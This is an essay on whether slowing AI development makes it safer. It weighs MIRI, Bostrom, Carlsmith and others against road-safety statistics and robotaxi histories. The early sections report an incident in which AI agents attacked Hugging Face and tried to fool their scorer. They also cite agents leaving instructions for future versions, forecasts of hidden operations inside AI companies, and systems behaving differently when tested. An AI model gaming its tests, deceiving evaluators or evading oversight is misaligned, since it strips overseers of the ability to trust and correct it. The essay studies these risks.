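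Kaplan, writing the day after the news broke, took the attack as proof that AI has no aims of its own. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks, and he said the model had simply finished its task and reported the results. The investigation makes this view hard to defend, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve problems and they were working on ways to get credit without solving them as intended. Kaplan is right that the aim grew out of the test, and nothing in Cotra's account suggests that the agents bore anyone ill will. But MIRI's argument doesn't require ill will, just as a car that showed its driver a false speed would be dangerous whatever the cause.

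Newport blames OpenAI. He compares the experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate and hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. His reading is compatible with Cotra's, since a reckless driver can also have an unreliable car. Either problem is a reason for OpenAI to be more careful.

If the hazard can act, the case for braking early gets stronger. MIRI argues that a capable enough system would treat any attempt to switch it off as an obstacle, so brakes that work today might not work on a later model. But agency also undermines the hope that slowing down will give people time to see farther ahead. Unlike fog, an AI system can learn what people are looking for. Once it has learned to pass its tests, it will keep passing them however often they are run, so extra months help only if the tests improve faster than the systems' ability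 to fool them.

Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and isn't sure there will be another as clear. These agents made little effort to hide from human investigators, and later agents might try harder. She thinks that within six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also writes that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about half a year earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a takeover. This is her impression, and nobody has a way to measure it, but she had better access to the evidence than most people who have commented.

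Some people did respond to the attack. OpenAI published two technical reports in late August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop shared security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort for open-source models. By November, Amodei could also point to a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, though it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed to it.

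A near miss is useful to a driver who slows down afterwards, but OpenAI may have had several before July. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a letter of 3 August in which state attorneys general referred to reports of multiple "red flags" inside the company before the break-in. One involved an agent that had left instructions for future versions of itself. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that even the attack has received too little attention. The record is short, but the warnings that stayed inside a company seem to have led to less change than the one that became public. That is worrying if Cotra is right that the next one may be easier to miss.

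### Could anyone learn from the first crash?

Most drivers who crash survive, and engineers can study the wreck. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the first real failure with superintelligence would be the last. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal", meaning the first time people run a system capable of killing them. Weaker systems fail all the time, and developers correct them and try again. If a system strong enough to defeat humanity has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct it. MIRI adds that many of the relevant problems don't appear in weaker systems, and that nobody can predict exactly when a system will become that powerful.

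In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million mission, lost contact with Earth after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could at least build another probe, but this one, despite competent engineers and years of preparation, first met those conditions when nobody could reach it for repairs.

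Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives the best reply in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He points out that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, such as catching an AI system in an attempt to take over. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real thing. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

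In the comments on *Irretrievability*, a reader quotes a related objection from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get the critical attempt right with the claim that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. If only the first claim is true, the danger is serious but people can prepare for it.

How much anyone can prepare depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the critic Clara Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from everything before it. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* asks what would change if researchers had three years to work with systems close to human level before anything was obviously superintelligent. He thinks it would be much harder to predict whether a takeover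 would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even without a sudden jump, an AI system may recognise a rehearsal and behave differently, which a lunar module can't do. The agents in July were already trying to fool their scorer.

If the first failure is final, drivers should be more cautious than they are on any real road. Carlsmith's reply is also a reason to slow down, because it relies on rehearsals, which take time. It supports taking small steps and testing carefully after each one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the rehearsals would reveal enough, and they want everyone to stop.

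### Why nobody can put a price on it

Kaplan points out that road accidents kill over a million people worldwide every year, and that society accepts this for the sake of convenience. A million deaths among eight billion people is a risk of about 1 in 8,000 a year. Insurers can break that figure down by age, type of car and driving record, and check the next year whether their predictions were right. People can tolerate such a risk partly because the deaths happen in separate accidents and the survivors can change the rules.

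Narayanan and Kapoor describe two sound ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer counts similar past events, and a poker player calculates from the exact rules of the game. Neither method works for superintelligence, because nobody has built one and there is no precise model of what it would do. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and vary widely. Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, has given both 10% over 20 years and more than 50%, and MIRI's own leaders give more than 90%.

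A clean record doesn't help much either. Suppose that labs had released 100 powerful models without a catastrophe. The usual statistical rule is to divide three by the number of trials, so we could be 95% confident that the risk was no more than about 3% per model. A 3% chance of extinction at every release would still be appalling. Even that estimate holds only if the next model resembles the last 100, and the labs are working to make it more capable.

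Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They give the example of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that it had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements later settled the question. Bengio's cliff is speculative in the same sense, because there may or may not be a cliff behind the fog. But astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it any closer, while AI labs approach the possible danger as they try to measure it. If research can settle whether the danger is real, the labs have a reason to go slowly until it does.

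Narayanan and Kapoor would resist that conclusion. They think a government needs better grounds than a contested guess before it restricts what people may build, and that estimates differing by orders of magnitude aren't good enough. They prefer policies that would help whether or not the cliff exists, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on the risks. The missing statistics are also a problem for anyone who says the road is safe, because a driver who has no idea how likely a cliff is can't call the chance negligible any more than she can call it 90%.

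## Would slowing down make the journey safer?

Slowing AI down may not make the journey safer. People who use the car crash analogy to argue for it usually assume that a stopped car is safe and that a slow car is safer than a fast one. A driver who can't see the road can pull over until the fog lifts, and she will probably be late but unharmed. But while AI development is paused, people will die whom more advanced AI might have saved, and some ways of slowing down could make the rest of the journey more dangerous.

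### The patient who can't wait for ever

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make superintelligence a serious worry with his 2014 book of that name. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but without it he will probably die within months, and if it works he gains years of better health. Bostrom argues that many people who share the worry have chosen the wrong comparison. Bengio and others, for example, have likened the race to Russian roulette, which a sensible person declines to play.

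About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", though the deaths would come more slowly. In the car analogy, one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the mountain road leads to the hospital.

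His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. If the launch went well, Bostrom assumes, everyone's risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

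(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. Someone who accepted a 95% chance of death would gain 30 years on average, because the lucky one in twenty would live so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would drop to 33%, which is still more than three times the gamble that Bengio says nobody should accept.

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's second model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it saves more expected life than it costs. On these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

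(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead once the risk is down to 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
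|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research is making no progress, waiting doesn't help, and if progress is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

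Bostrom then accounts for how people actually value their lives. In one case, the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also dislike gambling with their lives as much as people in health surveys typically do, they should wait 1.1 years. None of these changes makes the launch safe. With all these assumptions and a 50% risk today, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everybody.

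His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and get its help. In one of his scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the following year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk is 20% when AGI arrives, the best pause at that point is 1.3 years. In several scenarios, it is better to speed up before AGI so that this productive period starts sooner.

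Bostrom therefore sides with the people Krueger criticises for wanting to brake late. His plan depends on the final system being easy to study, but an AI system, unlike a heart in surgery, could try to mislead the people examining it. If it tried to fool its testers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the results of safety research could be least reliable during its most productive months.

### What a year's delay costs

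Each day, 170,000 people die. If we generously assume that superintelligence would save all of them, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million deaths. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the launch. Suppose there are eight billion people and a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is.

| Risk of killing everyone | Survivors if launched now | Survivors if launched in a year | Effect of waiting |
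|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 9% | 7,200 million | 7,224 million | 24 million more survive |
| Falls from 2% to 1.8% | 7,840 million | 7,795 million | 45 million fewer survive |

The delay is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, although the researchers are equally good at their jobs in both. If the risk starts at 10%, a year of delay has to reduce it by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

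These figures also reveal a problem with Bostrom's timing model, which has 2.5% of the world's population, or about 200 million people, dying each year. The actual figure of 62 million is less than 0.8%. He chose 2.5% because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. This makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. Under the same formula with the real death rate, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. The 8-month wait becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less once we allow for today's population growing older. Bostrom is right that people will die while we wait, but on his own way of counting, the case for patience is much stronger than his table suggests.

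### Who gets counted, and who gets asked

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, as his subtitle says. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and counting them can reverse the result. In the second case above, waiting leads to 45 million deaths but lowers the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. If survival would mean another 100 billion people, that reduction is worth 200 million lives in expectation. In earlier work on future generations, Bostrom concluded that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

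A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Suppose a medieval king's alchemist had offered an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. By the simple formula, the king should have accepted, and we probably wouldn't be here. Bostrom told another critic that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse this way of counting, and that he regards it as one voice in what he calls a "moral parliament". That is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that nobody should cite the paper as showing that the world ought to hurry.

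Häggström is angrier in *Full speed ahead!*. He says he finds the argument for haste abhorrent, though he has long counted Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI. He objects that the argument takes account of how long and how well people live but ignores most of what they want. If you asked an ordinary person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, he says, she would probably think the question was crazy. Bostrom does consider people's love for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren while the young would hurry for the sake of the old. This reasoning doesn't cover people who, like Häggström, care about generations not yet born.

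The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for himself, while superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people in perfect health. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. Häggström thinks that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes a little too far, but he wants the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The five polls compared in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) fall some way short of showing consent to an early launch, although none of them asked people to weigh a cure for ageing against a chance of extinction.

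### What piles up during a pause

A stopped car restarts from where it stopped, but AI development might jump ahead after a pause, because the chips and ideas it depends on could keep improving while nobody was allowed to train a larger model. When the pause ended, labs could use these improvements to make several years' progress very quickly. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. Bostrom lists it among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. If a pause lasted long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on home computers, where no government could control them.

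The earlier example, with a danger at step 120 of capability, shows why a jump would matter. Suppose a lab moving at 10 steps a month has the tests that can detect a danger 30 steps ahead, and it pauses for six months at step 70, before the danger is in range. If it then makes up all the lost progress at once, it reaches step 130, ten steps past the danger. If it had never paused, it would have detected the danger at step 90 and, after taking two months to halt, stopped at step 110.

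No one has tested this directly, since the labs ignored the 2023 letter that asked them to pause. The best evidence comes from an earlier case in which hardware had piled up. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in the leading image-recognition contest. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, and it got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The cards had been improving for years and the basic design of the network dated from the 1980s, so much of the progress only required someone to combine the two. This shows that a jump can happen, but it is weak evidence of how big one would be after a pause, when everybody would be looking out for it.

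One reply is that AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a ban on training bigger models would reduce the demand that pays for better ones, though companies would still want chips to run existing models. Another is that many new ideas can be tested only by training large models, so a pause would slow progress on those too. And even a lab that caught up completely would be no further ahead than if it had never stopped, while safety researchers would have had extra time. In the example, that is six more months to build tests that would let them see 60 steps ahead.

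Governments could also avoid the jump by lifting the restrictions gradually. If the lab in the example had to restart at 10 steps a month, it would see the danger in time, just as it would have without the pause. Another option is to pause the work that would otherwise pile up. Yudkowsky and Soares want their ban to include AI computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. That would leave a much smaller overhang, but governments would have to police far more people, and Bostrom fears that a control system strong enough for that could push the world toward totalitarianism. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to plan the end of a pause before starting one, and it is a better objection to a sudden stop and restart than to a steady limit on pace.

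### A fall from higher up

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne raise a more unsettling objection, which applies to almost every kind of safety work. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. If you refuse, she will break a few bones, but if you give it to her, she may die. Likewise, if an AI system is going to fail eventually, safety measures that delay the failure until the system is more powerful could make things worse.

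The argument has four premises:

- A serious failure will happen. Cappelen and colleagues define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

If safety measures prevent a small early disaster but risk a larger later one, that risk may have to be tiny for them to save lives on average. In an invented example, an AI system without safety measures will fail early and kill a million people, after which everyone gives up on the technology. With the measures, it will either never fail or fail later and kill all eight billion people. The measures then save lives in expectation only if the chance of the later failure is below 1 in 8,000.

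Someone who thinks safety can get that good would reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because precision gets harder the more of it you need. Hitting the bullseye in darts can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. A powerful system, however, can do enormous damage without aiming at anything. They also doubt that AI could reliably protect people from AI. Even if its power to protect usually kept up with its power to harm, a single period when it fell behind could be disastrous, and would be worse the later it came.

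The second premise fails if people can soften the fall. Handholds bolted to the rock make the climb easier and also give a falling climber something to grab, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that adding them could be a great idea. Many real safeguards are more like handholds than chalk. A circuit breaker that limits what a system can reach makes a failure less likely and reduces the damage if one happens anyway.

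The third premise is less important than it looks, because the first disaster need not be the last. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, since it will now be on the town, but nobody would sacrifice the village for that reason. In the invented example, an early disaster does some good only because people abandon AI afterwards. If they continue with AI, withholding safety measures adds a million deaths and prevents none. Safety measures could themselves increase the danger, however, if they tempt people to go further than they otherwise would. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that actors who care only about their own survival would accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques among them might not always reduce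 the danger.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but hardly anyone will accept its conclusion. It is a weak case against slowing down, since the climber's danger depends on her height and a slower climb doesn't take her any higher. A rule that she must stop at four feet would protect her completely, and the paper mentions a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence. The argument is a stronger objection to a lab that treats each improvement in safety as permission to build something more powerful.

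### "Run as fast as you can"

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 15 September 2026 he followed Amodei, who had just repeated his call for a slower pace, onto the main stage of Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* that Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can".

Huang's reasons come from engineering. According to Jeong (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, he called safety the top priority but said that nobody has to choose between safety and speed. He said companies can manage the risks with good enough test environments and shouldn't release a product unless they are sure it is safe. He also thinks the market already disciplines companies, so he sees no need for new rules. At another event the day before, he complained about confident forecasts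 that had failed, such as the prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Wallstreetcn reported that he defended recursive self-improvement at that event in the same way, saying a company can use it internally as long as it tests the result before release.

Much of this argument is sensible. Cars became useful because engineers built them, drove them and fixed what broke, and a company that never builds a stronger model will learn little about how one behaves. Huang's advice to develop fast and release carefully is also close to Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But Huang's advice assumes that the danger starts when a product is released. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so holding a model back protects the public only if the model stays inside its test environment.

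Huang's view of the risk has also hardened. He told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, a few weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A zero is hard to defend when nobody has a method for estimating the probability. Huang also sells the chips that a faster race would need. A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, though, and Amodei has one too.

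Amodei argued at Dreamforce that AI's benefits could continue during a slowdown, though those who want speed often treat a slowdown as if it would stop them. According to Jeong, he said people are getting only 5% to 10% of the value that existing AI could provide, so its use could keep spreading while the frontier advanced more slowly. If that is roughly right, a slowdown would delay the cures that only stronger models could find, but hospitals could keep adopting existing models.

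In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the benefits could be wonderful. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and Yudkowsky once spent several years trying to hasten it. But they object that rushing would forfeit these benefits. They argue that we wouldn't lose lives by delaying, because a superintelligence built in haste would kill the people it was supposed to save. They reject the idea that the only choice is between now and never, and compare rushing to jumping off a cliff because the altitude makes you uncomfortable, instead of looking for another way down the mountain.

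For people who are dying now, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest ordinary medical research, AI systems built for narrow medical tasks, and preserving the brains of the dead until doctors can revive them. Brain preservation is a very long shot, because nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. The other two matter more, since MIRI thinks safe superintelligence could take generations and most people alive today would not live to see it. Bostrom's model gives some support to the medical approach. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch if people could expect the death rate from ageing to fall by 90% within five years without AGI. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how likely a launch is to kill everyone, how much waiting would help, and how far medicine can get without superintelligence.

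John Thornhill, a technology columnist, makes a case for safeguards to people who care about speed and don't worry about extinction. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), he warns that without stronger safeguards, any disaster could set off a furious public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. A driver in a hurry has the same reason to check her brakes, because a crash would delay her far longer than a trip to the garage. The polls that Hendrix compared suggest that many people would be ready to be angry after a disaster.

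Thornhill's prediction is plausible but far from certain. Nuclear power is the obvious precedent, but American utilities had already sharply cut their reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The attack on Hugging Face didn't stop OpenAI from building stronger models. The backlash he expects would probably require a disaster with many victims. In Cappelen and colleagues' climbing analogy, such a disaster might also be the low fall the climber needed, provided that the regulators' overreaction kept her from climbing again.

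## What made cars safer, and does it carry over?

The history of cars gives some support to Huang's claim that nobody has to choose between safety and speed. Americans drove about 3.6 times as many miles in 2024 as in 1966, yet 23% fewer people died on the roads. At the 1966 death rate per mile, about 181,000 people would have died in 2024 instead of 39,254. Supporters of fast AI development can reasonably hope for something similar, but cars became safer for several reasons, some of which have no counterpart in AI.

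### Six decades of safer driving

Road-safety researchers usually count deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which adjusts for the growth in traffic. The US figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's yearly series, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Billion miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
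| 1973 | 55,096 | 1,313 | 4.20 |
| 1974 | 46,049 | 1,281 | 3.60 |
| 1984 | 44,377 | 1,720 | 2.58 |
| 1995 | 41,817 | 2,423 | 1.73 |
| 2005 | 43,510 | 2,989 | 1.46 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

The rate rose during the pandemic but is falling again. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, puts it at 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

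Congress passed the first national vehicle safety act in 1966, and the first standards took effect in 1968. The death rate fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 1966 to 2024, the same as from 1946 to 1966, so the later decline alone doesn't show that the standards caused it. They may still have helped, because the rate had started to climb in the early 1960s and might have kept climbing without them. To find out whether they did, researchers have to look at what particular safety features do in crashes.

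Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* drew on NHTSA studies that compared vehicles built just before and just after a model gained a safety feature. If 1,000 drivers without seat belts died in frontal crashes in cars built to 1960 standards, a steering column that absorbs the impact would have saved 121 of them, a belt another 369 and an airbag another 129, leaving 381 deaths. Using effects like these to work backwards from real deaths, Kahane estimated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

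By 2012 the average vehicle was 56% less likely to kill its occupants than one from the late 1950s, given the same driver, mileage and roads. The actual death rate for occupants fell 81% between 1960 and 2012, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA*. Better vehicles alone would have reduced every 100 deaths to 44. The actual fall was to 19, so other changes must have prevented more than half of those 44 deaths. These include safer roads, better emergency care and less drink-driving. *Temporal trends in motor vehicle fatalities in the United States* links the decline to policies against risky behaviour, most of which began in the 1980s. Crashes involving drunk drivers caused about 48% of road deaths in 1982 and 30% in 2024.

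Seat belts saved few lives until people wore them. New cars had to have them from 1968, but the number of lives that vehicle technology saved each year stayed at around 4,000 from 1978 to 1983, when belt use declined for a time. Then states began to require drivers to buckle up, and by 1988 the figure had passed 11,000. About 91% of adults in front seats now wear a belt, but 48% of the vehicle occupants who died in 2024 were not wearing one, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Similarly, a good way to monitor AI models doesn't help while the lab that invented it leaves it switched off during a busy month.

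### What happened when the speed limit changed

In 1974 the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour (89 km/h) to save fuel during the oil crisis. Road deaths fell by 16% in a year. The limit doesn't explain the whole drop, because people also drove 2.5% fewer miles. The death rate per mile had also already been falling by about 5% a year, though in 1974 it fell by 14%.

The limit's removal provides better evidence, because states raised their limits at different times and by different amounts. Congress loosened the national limit in 1987 and repealed it in 1995. *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) attributed a 3.2% increase in road deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the higher limits, or about 12,500 deaths according to UIC's *Higher Speed Limits Cost Lives*. The study counted deaths on all types of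 road, which matters because a faster motorway can draw traffic away from more dangerous country roads.

*The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) covers US states from 1993 to 2017 and adjusts for unemployment, seat belt use and the share of young drivers. Each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum speed limit was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and freeways.

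A lower speed limit on fast roads would not prevent most traffic deaths. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* points out that 77% of the deaths in 2008 happened at 55 miles per hour or less, and that a national limit would cost money to enforce and make journeys longer.

In the decade after the repeal, the overall death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.46 because safer cars and belt use more than made up for the extra deaths from higher speeds. The total alone therefore doesn't show the harm from speed. In the same way, AI could become safer overall even if the race made it more dangerous than it needed to be.

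The 8.5% figure can't be used to estimate how much a slower pace would reduce the risk from AI, because no speed-limit study measures the equivalent of the pace of AI development. A car's speed determines how hard it hits something. The pace of AI development is more like how often carmakers bring out a new, more powerful engine, and whether anyone has had time to study the crashes involving the last one.

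### What drivers do with better brakes

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that cars travel faster than they otherwise would "because they are provided with brakes". He was defending patents, cartels and other restrictions on competition, which he thought often gave companies the security to invest in something new. People who work on AI safety can similarly argue that reliable safeguards will let labs move faster.

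The example of the driver in the fog, who can see 50 metres, shows that he was right about cars. Her fastest safe speed was about 65 km/h. With brakes half as strong, it would be about 51 km/h. But if she gets the better brakes and speeds up from 51 to 65 km/h, she still needs all 50 metres to stop, because she has used the whole improvement to arrive sooner. If the brakes fail, she will also hit the tree with about 60% more energy.

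Something like this has already happened in AI. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which made chatbots polite and useful enough for millions of people to want them. This benefited users, but it also brought more money into the race.

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that drivers had offset the entire benefit of the 1966 safety rules by taking more risks. This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected. He used the pattern of deaths before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and found that just as many had died with them. Engineering studies had implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment. Peltzman argued that more reckless driving had caused more crashes, and that additional pedestrian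 deaths had offset the lives saved inside cars.

Most later researchers found a smaller effect or none. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no evidence of an offset. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) analysed crashes involving 236,000 vehicles and credited the standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths. Cars that met the standards were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's explanation predicts. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

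There is still some evidence that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought this effect was large enough to matter, although they could not measure it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers instead of national totals and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers traded the added safety for quicker trips. Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved would be too high if drivers compensated, since he assumed that they would have driven the same way without the equipment.

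Peltzman no longer defends his original estimate. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the research "primitive" and says he would ask a student who handed it in today to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic idea and argue about the size of the effect. That seems fair, and the size matters for AI too. Suppose each new model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a lab trains two a year, for a yearly risk of about 2%. A new safety technique then halves the risk per model.

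| Models trained each year | Yearly risk with the new technique | Share of the benefit spent on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1% | None |
| 3 | About 1.5% | Half |
| 4 | About 2% | All |

Labs could respond to better safeguards by taking more risk, and could offset more of the safety gain than drivers do. A driver barely notices her airbag, but a lab knows what its safeguards are for and may plan around them. If it trains a stronger model whenever its estimated risk falls below a fixed limit, better safeguards will let it train the next one sooner, and the risk will rise back toward the limit. Safety research then speeds up development without making it much safer. That could be worthwhile if the limit is low enough, but the lab would be making that choice for everyone else, much as Peltzman's drivers did for pedestrians.

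### Did the careless robotaxi companies lose?

A company might be more careful than a driver because its customers and investors can leave. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, with self-driving cars as their main example. Waymo was relatively cautious and grew, while Uber and Cruise had worse safety records and left the business. They write that in many cases "market forces will provide an adequate incentive" for developers to prevent accidents, with regulation to fill the gaps (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

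In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had picked her up more than five seconds earlier, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the employee who was supposed to take over was looking at her phone. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test there. The company resumed testing elsewhere on a smaller scale and handed the programme to a competitor, Aurora, in 2020.

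Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* describes how one of its taxis collided with an emergency vehicle in August 2023, days after regulators approved all-day paid service in the city. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

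The crashes badly damaged both companies, but state governments imposed much of the punishment. Money was also a factor, since Uber was making heavy losses when it gave up, and General Motors blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. Three companies are a small sample, and their histories fit two theories equally well: that markets reward care, and that markets reward care when a regulator can take a careless company off the road.

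Careful companies can also suffer because of careless ones. Soon after Cruise stopped, Naked Capitalism's *Self Driving Cars Hit the Wall* (2023) quoted the transport writer Christian Wolmar as saying that driverless cars had "failed miserably". He was wrong about Waymo, which by November 2026 was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

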